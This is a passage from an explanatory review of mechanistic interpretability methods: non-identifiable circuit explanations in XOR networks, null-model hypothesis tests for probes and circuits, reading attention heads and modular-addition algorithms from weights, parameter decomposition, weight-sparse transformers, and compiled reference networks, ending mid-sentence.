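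In the 410-million-parameter model, the scores for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability, which makes rotations seem trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can partly learn the task.

Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses such a variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols this way. This is only weak evidence that linear maps miss little, because most researchers have searched with linear maps and would have been unlikely to find a non-linear variable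 even if there were many.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too, by linking features that are causally unrelated to the hypothesised variable so that they imitate it. For example, a linear map with somewhat more freedom than a rotation could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check carefully for these spurious links.

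### Over 45,000 explanations of one small network

Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee that only one description will fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there can be several valid maps between a single network and a single algorithm. An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence and criteria leave only one candidate. To test whether the usual criteria make explanations identifiable, Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could check a huge number of candidates. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

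The researchers first searched for circuits by testing every combination of neurons and connections with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

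A neuron can have several interpretations because its function depends on which activations count as "true". In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, one neuron was most active when both inputs were false and least active when both were true. This neuron computes "neither input is true" if activations above 0.321 count as true, and "the inputs are not both true" if the threshold is −0.003. Each choice affects which gates fit the neurons in the next layer, so the number of combinations of interpretations grows quickly.

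They also searched in the other order, starting with two candidate algorithms. One computes "at least one" and "not both", and answers "true" if both hold. The other computes "only a" and "only b", and answers "true" if either holds.

| a | b | At least one | Not both | Only a | Only b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | false | true |
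| false | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| true | true | true | false | false | false | false |

The algorithms give the same answers but differ in their intermediate steps. For example, only the algorithm in the middle two columns treats "both false" and "both true" differently before the last step. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching these algorithms to neurons with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

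The total of more than 45,000 explanations somewhat overstates the problem. The search allowed neurons to represent only true or false, but the neuron above seems to hold a graded quantity that falls as more inputs become true, which would explain why both thresholds work. Some of the algorithms are also nearly the same. In that second network, four of 56 XOR formulas matched perfectly, but two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for a statement or its negation. "At least one, not both" and "only a, only b" differ more seriously, because no relabelling of true and false turns one into the other.

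The number of explanations also depends on the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are undercounts because the search skipped any circuit that kept more than about 70% of the network.

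Adding tasks had the opposite effect. When a network with three neurons per layer had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each additional gate, up to four. A network with more tasks probably has fewer spare neurons that could support another explanation.

### What such small networks can show

One counterexample is enough to prove that a perfect circuit or perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not guarantee a unique explanation. Tiny networks are ideal for finding one because researchers can list the competing explanations instead of guessing whether any exist.

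Results from these networks can't show how many rival descriptions would fit a language model. Language models are much wider, which should increase the number, but they also perform many more tasks, which should reduce it. The XOR task has only four inputs, so two algorithms could disagree on at most 16 pairs of base and source inputs. With sentences, the number of possible pairs is practically unlimited, so a wrong description has many more chances to fail.

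Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 perfect circuits there. Any perfect circuit through the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuits or at least 3,209. The task is still very easy, and the researchers could search the last layers only because they had designed them to be narrow. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

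### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The mistake was testing many places without correcting for the number of tests. If you test 1,000 places at the usual 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance.

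*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It uses the term "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The random Pythia models with an IIA of 100% are an example. In another, Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

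The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on luck, such as the choice of data or the best of many runs | Repeated runs, error margins, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | Reporting how much the explanation gets wrong |
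| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Fewer permitted explanations or more informative tests |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The experiment measures something other than what the claim is about | Comparison with a network that lacks the described part |

The dead salmon was a case of estimation error, which a standard correction removes. Mismatch is harder to notice. A researcher who finds that a probe can predict sentiment from a layer may report that the network computes sentiment there, although the information could have come from the words in the input. More data would only make the estimate of the probe's accuracy more precise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because neither more data nor a better baseline is enough to solve it.

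### Which null models to run

A *null model* is a network that lacks the described part. Researchers run the same analysis on it as on the original network, including any training of probes or alignment maps, and compare the scores. What this comparison tests depends on which null model they use.

| Null model | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the method of analysis are enough to produce the result |
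| Random layers, original word vectors | The word vectors already contain the information |
| One block reinitialised | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Activations randomly rotated | The result has little to do with particular neurons |
| Early checkpoint | The result appeared before the ability it is supposed to explain |

Some of these controls are useless for some claims. For example, a linear probe retrained on rotated activations would score the same as before, because it can learn the rotated directions. Rotation is more useful for testing claims that individual neurons have meanings.

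To turn the comparison into a test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a standard formula. If a researcher runs B null models and k of them score at least as high as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the real network, and 2/21, or about 0.095, if one does. So 20 null models are just enough to reach the usual 5% threshold. Running them usually takes modest compute, since they don't need training.

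The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models for each. The first kind predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from random ones at any layer. A random network still preserves much information about which words are in a review, which may be enough to recognise many negative reviews.

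In probes for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore read it even if the trained layers added nothing, so the difference between the trained and random networks is a better measure of what training added than the probe's accuracy alone.

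The third test checked whether a language model has a map of the world. Earlier work had found that linear probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations on its name. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers on top of them, this fell to about 38% by the last layers, while with the trained layers it rose slightly. The trained layers therefore do seem to add geographical information. But most of the information the probe used was already in the word vectors, and someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much the layers contributed.

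The same test would have exposed the problem with flexible alignment maps. If 20 random models all reach an IIA of 100%, a trained model that also reaches 100% has a p-value of 21/21, or 1, so its score is no evidence for the description. Sutter and colleagues found no good map for the random model on unseen names, so a high score for the trained model on those names would be some evidence. Researchers should therefore run the null model on new names, objects or topics, not just on new combinations of old ones.

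### Testing a circuit against chance

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues applied formal hypothesis tests to circuits, adding them to ordinary measures such as how well a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes their work as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends.

For example, one possible null hypothesis for the 26-head circuit in the Mary-and-John task is that its heads are no better than 26 chosen at random. To test this, a researcher could draw 100 random sets of 26 heads, ablate all the other heads each time, and count how many sets recover at least as much of the logit gap as the published circuit. If three did, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Unlike a comparison with random weights, this test keeps the network the same and changes only the choice of heads.

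Such a test is easy to pass because most random sets would lack a head that the task needs. A harder test would replace only a few heads in the circuit with others from the same layers. Even then, a good result would show only that the circuit is better than chance. Wang and colleagues' circuit would probably pass, but so might the cruder circuit that left out the backup heads but matched the full model more closely.

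### When several descriptions survive

Null models can rule out descriptions that fit any network, but not a rival description that fits the trained network for a different reason. For example, both XOR algorithms could fit the trained network better than they fit a random one and still contradict each other.

One response is to allow fewer descriptions, for instance by accepting only linear maps or preferring the smallest circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restrictions mainly for probes and similar tools, which can fit the same data in many ways. The choice of restriction is an assumption, and researchers should report it as one. The simplest description is often not unique, as Méloux and colleagues found with their circuits. They also ask whether to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

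Another response is to test the network in more informative ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input x is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy x, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces every output. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference can break it because the units are interchangeable.

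If we set A to 1 while x is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains. Each intervention is an ordinary swap, since 1 is the value the unit would have had if x had been 1. A description that has made a wrong prediction stays ruled out however many tests we add, so more tests can only help. In a large network, it is hard to know which tests to run, because backup pathways may become active only in some contexts.

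The last option is to accept several descriptions, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Accepting several seems sensible if the descriptions agree on everything that matters. But two descriptions of a network may agree only on the tests run so far and differ on a new kind of input. In the example with A and B, a person who believed that only B mattered would predict every output correctly until something changed A. Without further tests, the accurate report is that either unit is enough to explain the outputs, not that one particular unit produces them.

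## Checking the part against the weights

Swaps and null models test what a network's activations hold. A description of a mechanism also covers how the network computes those activations, which depends on the weights. A narrow set of prompts never fully determines the weights. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix and turns (1, 0) into (3, 0), and a researcher tries only multiples of (1, 0). The matrix might have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), or the rows (3, 7) and (0, −2). Both matrices give the same activations on every tested input, but on the input (0, 1) the first outputs (0, 1) and the second outputs (7, −2).

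Similarly, finding a feature in the activations doesn't directly reveal which weights create, use or transform it, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features*.

Some researchers study the computation by training a substitute for it. A *transcoder*, for example, is a wide network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using units that are easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers of their small language model with transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output. Some of these transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, and raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by as little as 0.18 when tested on the same kind of activations. When each one instead received activations altered by the earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations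 did badly on the original ones. A true copy of each layer would have done about equally well in both tests, so these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for each other's errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, but their errors still added up when all four were in place.

### What a head attends to and what it copies

Attention heads are the easiest parts to read from the weights alone, because their four weight matrices work in pairs. If x is the vector at the current token and y the vector at an earlier one, the match between query and key is

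(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y,

and attending fully to the earlier token adds W_O W_V y to the residual stream. The product W_Qᵀ W_K therefore determines what the head attends to, and the product W_O W_V determines what it copies. The individual matrices are less informative, because someone could double every query weight and halve every key weight without changing a single score.

Researchers can translate both products into tokens. To translate W_O W_V, they multiply it by the vector for each token, then multiply the results by the model's final matrix. This calculation requires no prompts, and it gives a table of how much attending to each token raises the logit of every token in the vocabulary. If the largest numbers are on the diagonal, the head copies, meaning that it raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

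*Induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences, are the standard example. After "Ada Lovelace met Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token and so records, at "Lovelace", that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it.

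If this account is right, two tables computed from the weights should have strong diagonals. The first is the induction head's table for copying. The second combines the induction head's query-key product with the earlier head's value-output product, and gives the match between each token and the record of each possible previous token. Suppose the match is 4 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Only "Lovelace" comes after "Ada", so it scores 4 and the other three tokens score 0. The softmax then gives "Lovelace" 95% of the attention.

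Elhage and colleagues found heads with both properties in small transformers that had no feed-forward layers. In an ordinary transformer, feed-forward layers also change the stream between the two heads, so the tables describe only the direct path from one head to the other. Using the tables also relies on the assumption that a single head is the right unit to study.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

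The best-known case of finding a whole algorithm in the weights is modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that results wrap around like the hours on a clock.

The network's algorithm treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 + 10 becomes 240° + 300° = 540°, which points in the same direction as 180°, or 6 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles, but it can use the formula

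cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Each possible answer c then gets a logit proportional to cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct.

Nanda and colleagues found the components of this algorithm in the trained weights. The vectors for the numbers consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at a few frequencies, and the weights that turn neurons into logits used the same frequencies. Ablating these frequencies ruined the answers, unlike ablating the others.

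Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can learn a different algorithm. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but they use the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, all the sums below come to 6.

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
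| 1 + 5 | 30° and 150° | 90° | 0.50 |
| 8 + 10 | 240° and 300° | 270° | 0.87 |
| 0 + 6 | 0° and 180° | none | 0 |

The midpoints for 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 lie on the same line through the centre, so a network that treats opposite directions alike can output 6 for both sums. The midpoint for 0 + 6 is the centre, which gives no information about the sum. The network therefore needs several circles with the numbers spaced differently.

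Finding circles in the token vectors and checking the answers can't show which algorithm a network used, because the results would be the same for both. The algorithms differ in the later steps, where the strength of the signal from one circle depends on how far apart the two numbers are only if the network uses the midpoint method. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to add angles, while those with attention fixed at equal shares used midpoints. So one network's weights can confirm a description of that network, but not of another network that does the same task.

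### Splitting the weights into pieces

Researchers studying modular addition could recognise the mathematics once they saw it, but for most of what a language model does, nobody knows what to look for. *Parameter decomposition* therefore tries to split the weights into meaningful pieces without specifying in advance what the pieces do.

Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix W into pieces of the simplest possible kind, called *rank-one* matrices:

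W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece measures how far the input extends along a direction V and outputs a direction U multiplied by that amount. Δ is whatever the pieces leave over, so the pieces and Δ always add up to the original weights. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The matrix diag(3, 1), which has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), can be split into diag(3, 0) and diag(0, 1). On the input (1, 0), diag(3, 0) outputs (3, 0) and diag(0, 1) outputs (0, 0), so diag(0, 1) could be wholly or partly removed without changing the output. On the input (0, 1), only diag(0, 1) contributes to the output.

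We can also split diag(3, 1) into one piece with the rows (3, 3) and (0, 0) and another with the rows (0, −3) and (0, 1). The input (0, 1) then needs both pieces, because the first outputs an unwanted 3 that the second has to cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer splits in which each input needs as few pieces as possible, which favours diag(3, 0) and diag(0, 1).

They also need a strict rule for when a piece counts as unneeded. Suppose two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes both together would count both as unneeded. But removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, including partly, so both of these pieces count as needed.

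Without this rule, a decomposition could be little more than a list of answers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3. Someone could invent a "×3" piece for the input 1, another "×3" piece for the input 2, and a "×(−3)" piece so that the three add up to "×3". If only the matching piece is active on each input, every output is correct. But if the other "×3" piece is also left on, the network multiplies by 6. The invented pieces fail the strict rule because they change the output on inputs they were not made for.

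### What the training rewards

Nobody can try every combination of thousands of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the decomposition to pass the combinations they do try. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can end up at any strength, and Δ always has importance 0.

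The loss has five terms, each multiplied by an adjustable constant.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's output when an optimiser picks the most harmful values of r |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the values of r are random |
| Importance minimality | Many pieces with high importance on the same token |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many tokens |
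| Delta penalty | A large remainder Δ |

Both reconstruction terms measure *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Random removals test typical combinations but can badly underestimate the divergence that the worst combinations cause. For the adversarial term, an optimiser therefore repeatedly adjusts the values of r to increase the divergence, while training adjusts the pieces to reduce it.

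The importance minimality term sums gᵖ over all pieces and tokens. The power p starts at 2, which makes training easier, and gradually falls to 0.4. An importance of 0.25 adds only 0.06 to the term at the start but 0.57 at the end, more than half of what an importance of 1 adds. This pushes training to drop pieces that matter only slightly.

That term gives no reason to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs. If the piece is important on eight tokens, four for each job, its penalty is 8, and two separate pieces would have the same total penalty, 4 + 4 = 8. The frequency term multiplies each piece's total by log₂(1 + total), so splitting the piece lowers the penalty from 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece is.

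The delta penalty is the average squared size of the entries in Δ. It stops the decomposition from hiding important computation in the remainder.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to all 24 weight matrices in the four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. They provided 38,912 pieces, and the decomposition used about 10,000. Processing a token required an average of 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%. The number in use hardly changed in separate runs with between half and four times as many pieces available.

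The table gives the model's loss when different pieces are kept and Δ is left out in every case. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces left in | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
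| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With 205 pieces per token, the loss is 3.02, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original had already reached 3.02 after 8% of its training, so the pieces leave out much of what it learned later. The sparse autoencoder in GPT-4 degraded performance about as much, but it replaced only one layer, whereas this decomposition covers every layer of a much smaller model.

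The pieces can also be used to check whether a head is the right unit. The query-key product becomes a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece, and each pair's contribution to the attention score can be calculated separately. In the model's second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, like the earlier head that induction relies on. But the pair of pieces responsible also has this effect in other heads of the layer, so labelling only that one head the "previous-token head" would miss part of the mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while ablating most other query pieces made little difference.

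However, the decomposition is not unique. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it from a different random start and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the similarity averaged 0.48 for the directions that pieces write and 0.52 for those they read. A perfect match would be 1, and untrained pieces scored about 0.13. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more consistent, at 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case agreement between runs is a poor test of faithfulness.

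Although the pieces are simple, the rule for when each one matters is complex. The network that estimates their importance has eight layers and is larger than the model it helps to explain.

### When an optimiser chooses what to remove

A small set of pieces can be misleading. After the prompt "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues found that keeping only six pieces raised this to 0.895. The pieces formed two plausible pathways, one carrying the information that the princess is female and the other responding to the verb "lost". The same six pieces also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

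But when an optimiser chose which of the other pieces to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces were enough to produce the word but not to suppress pathways that favour other words. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched again for a set that could withstand such choices, they needed 150 pieces. Most circuit studies remove everything outside the circuit at once, so the set of six would pass their test.

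The whole decomposition has the same weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the supposedly unimportant pieces for different numbers of steps, then measured how far the output diverged from the original model's.

| Optimiser steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the altered model is far worse than random guessing, even though every piece marked as fully important is still at full strength.

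This decomposition therefore isn't mechanistically faithful by Bushnaq and colleagues' own definition, but they argue that the definition is too strict when taken literally. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each add a little noise to a logit, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. Normally the noise cancels, but an optimiser that removes only the negative pieces raises the logit by 5. It would be odd to conclude that the model was using all 1,000 pieces.

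This argument probably doesn't account for the whole collapse. To stop the optimiser from exploiting noise on individual inputs, Bushnaq and colleagues made it use the same removals for all 128 passages in a test batch, and the output still collapsed. They suspect that much more robust decompositions are possible, but don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that someone might actually want to make.

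That is reasonable for editing, where a person chooses a few pieces to change. It is less reassuring for declaring a model safe after inspecting only its important pieces. It also gives less reason to expect that many small explanations can be combined into a large one. If one set of pieces explains one prompt and another set explains a second, the combined set should work on both prompts, but this is guaranteed only if each set still works when the other's pieces are added.

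### Rewiring a model by hand

If a label correctly describes what a piece does, changing the piece should have predictable effects. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one feed-forward matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to ordinary colons. They edited one of these pieces, keeping the direction it reads and replacing the direction it writes with the one that raises the logit for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and its predictions elsewhere changed much less.

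Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with ordinary training of a small addition to the same matrix. Training on 10 examples caused fewer side effects than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more in text generally. Training on 947 examples caused fewer in both. The researchers acknowledge that the case they chose was easy because a few pieces of the model seemed to deal only with emoticons.

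The edit is good evidence about what the piece responds to, since ordinary colons were mostly unaffected. It is weaker evidence about what the piece originally did, because almost any piece that responds only to emoticons could be edited to produce "o", whatever it produced before.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested both directions. They studied a 12-layer model that had learned the usual Python abbreviations in "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They looked for the pieces that the model uses on these two prompts and left everything else in the remainder. They then chose two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to "numpy" and one to "pandas", and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions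 on most other text hardly changed.

This is a stricter test than the emoticon edit, because the result depends on what each piece originally wrote. The decomposition had not been trained to survive such swaps. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the best of many attempts.

They also showed why the training has to include ordinary text. When they decomposed the model using only the two prompts, the pieces reproduced its answers, but removing them caused heavy side effects. This is the same problem as with the matrix tested only on multiples of (1, 0), where the second column could have any values.

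The pieces found this way depend on the chosen prompts, even when ordinary text is included. Pieces that are always active together on those prompts can merge into one. In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 pieces for the two import prompts, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same prompts.

The method can also miss duplicates. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a tiny network to copy a number in two separate layers, either of which was enough on its own. The decomposition missed many of the pieces involved, because the importance penalty favors leaving out any piece that another can replace. They found signs of the same problem when they decomposed a model's handling of CSS, a language for styling web pages. In a model with backup heads, like the one in the Mary-and-John task, backup pieces could therefore end up in the remainder.

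### A known circuit in the weights

Cao and colleagues extended the approach to the indirect object circuit in September 2026. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the activations, so the piece is active only when the feature is. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues' reconstruction terms use only the model's final output.

A decomposition of all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small produced 442,368 pieces, without using any labels from the known circuit. In one of the circuit's induction heads, the pieces included a query piece that responds to names and a key piece that responds to tokens following names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. Output pieces from this head and from a head that detects duplicates were among the strongest inputs to one of the S-Inhibition Heads. Removing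 a query-key pair from the S-Inhibition Head's weights substantially reduced its attention to the repeated name.

This extends the account from heads to particular weights, and the removals are direct tests. However, Cao and colleagues already knew which heads to examine, so the result confirms a known circuit but does not show that the method could have discovered it. Some pieces are also less specific than the task requires. For instance, the induction head's piece represents "token following a name" rather than "token following John".

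Cao and colleagues also compared their method with Bushnaq and colleagues' on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four passages on which a piece was active and a fifth taken from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
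| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

Bushnaq and colleagues' method performed at or near chance on the larger models. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to it, since it was designed to decompose all of a model's matrices together. The test also measures whether a piece is active on similar passages, not whether it is faithful. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or negative effects on their measures. None of those measures uses an optimiser to search for the worst combination, so their pieces could be easier to interpret but fail just as badly under such a search.

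### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

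They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. When they instead removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

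The circuit for closing strings has nine connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

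Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the average shrinks as the list grows. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket over 10. The full model and ordinary models of similar ability did make this mistake, closing long nested lists with one bracket. Predicting an unexpected error from the weights is much stronger evidence for a description of the circuit than reproducing correct answers.

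These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To learn about existing models, they also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. They changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second task.

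Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even in the sparse models, their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. To test whether activations with the same meaning are interchangeable, they replaced each unit's range of activations with two values, which worked for some tasks but not for others. Early results also suggested that it is much harder for a circuit to work when the units outside it can take any value they have on ordinary text than when mean ablation fixes each one at its average. For example, a unit that is 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half has a mean of 1, so mean ablation never tests the circuit with either of the unit's actual values.

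## Testing the method on networks whose workings are known

When a new test finds a planner in a language model, researchers can't look up whether the model has one or the test is wrong. They can check the test by trying it on networks whose workings are known, as doctors try a new blood test on people whose condition they already know. Doctors need ill people as well as healthy ones, since a test that always came back negative would be right about everyone healthy. Null models, such as networks with random weights, correspond to the healthy people. To find out whether a test can detect a described part, researchers also need networks that definitely contain it. *Bench the Weights* (2026) mentions a similar practice in software, called mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests detect them.

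For a long time, researchers usually tested methods against circuits that people had worked out by hand, such as the 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that nobody knows whether such circuits are right. If an automatic search finds a different circuit, the search could be the correct one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds that there is still no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Researchers therefore make *reference networks*, whose internal computation they fix in advance.

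### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes a feed-forward layer, and an operation that collects information from other tokens becomes an attention head.

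One of their programs computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "xacx", it works like this:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token an x? (feed-forward layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The head attends equally to every token up to the current one, so it averages the ones and zeros. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. The stream for this program has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and two for the two rows of the table. The network also has an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end that do nothing, because the architecture requires the two kinds of layer to alternate. If an interpretability method attributes a function to either of these layers, its result is wrong.

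Most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and no two variables overlap, so a method that examined one neuron at a time could do well on them and still fail on a language model. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. However, Gupta and colleagues point out that parts of the network that were zero before compression stay zero.

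Language models can now write network weights too, as they did for game-playing networks in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). One of these networks had only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Networks written this way could add variety to the reference networks, but these ones are about as sparse as compiled networks, and nobody has yet established how relevant they are to trained networks.

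### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues wanted reference networks that look more like ordinary ones, so they produced theirs by training. They started from a 2022 method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, which assigns each step of a program to a part of the network. During training, the method makes the same interchange intervention in the program and the network, and penalises any difference between their outputs.

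The trouble is that the rest of the network can still do anything. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three units:

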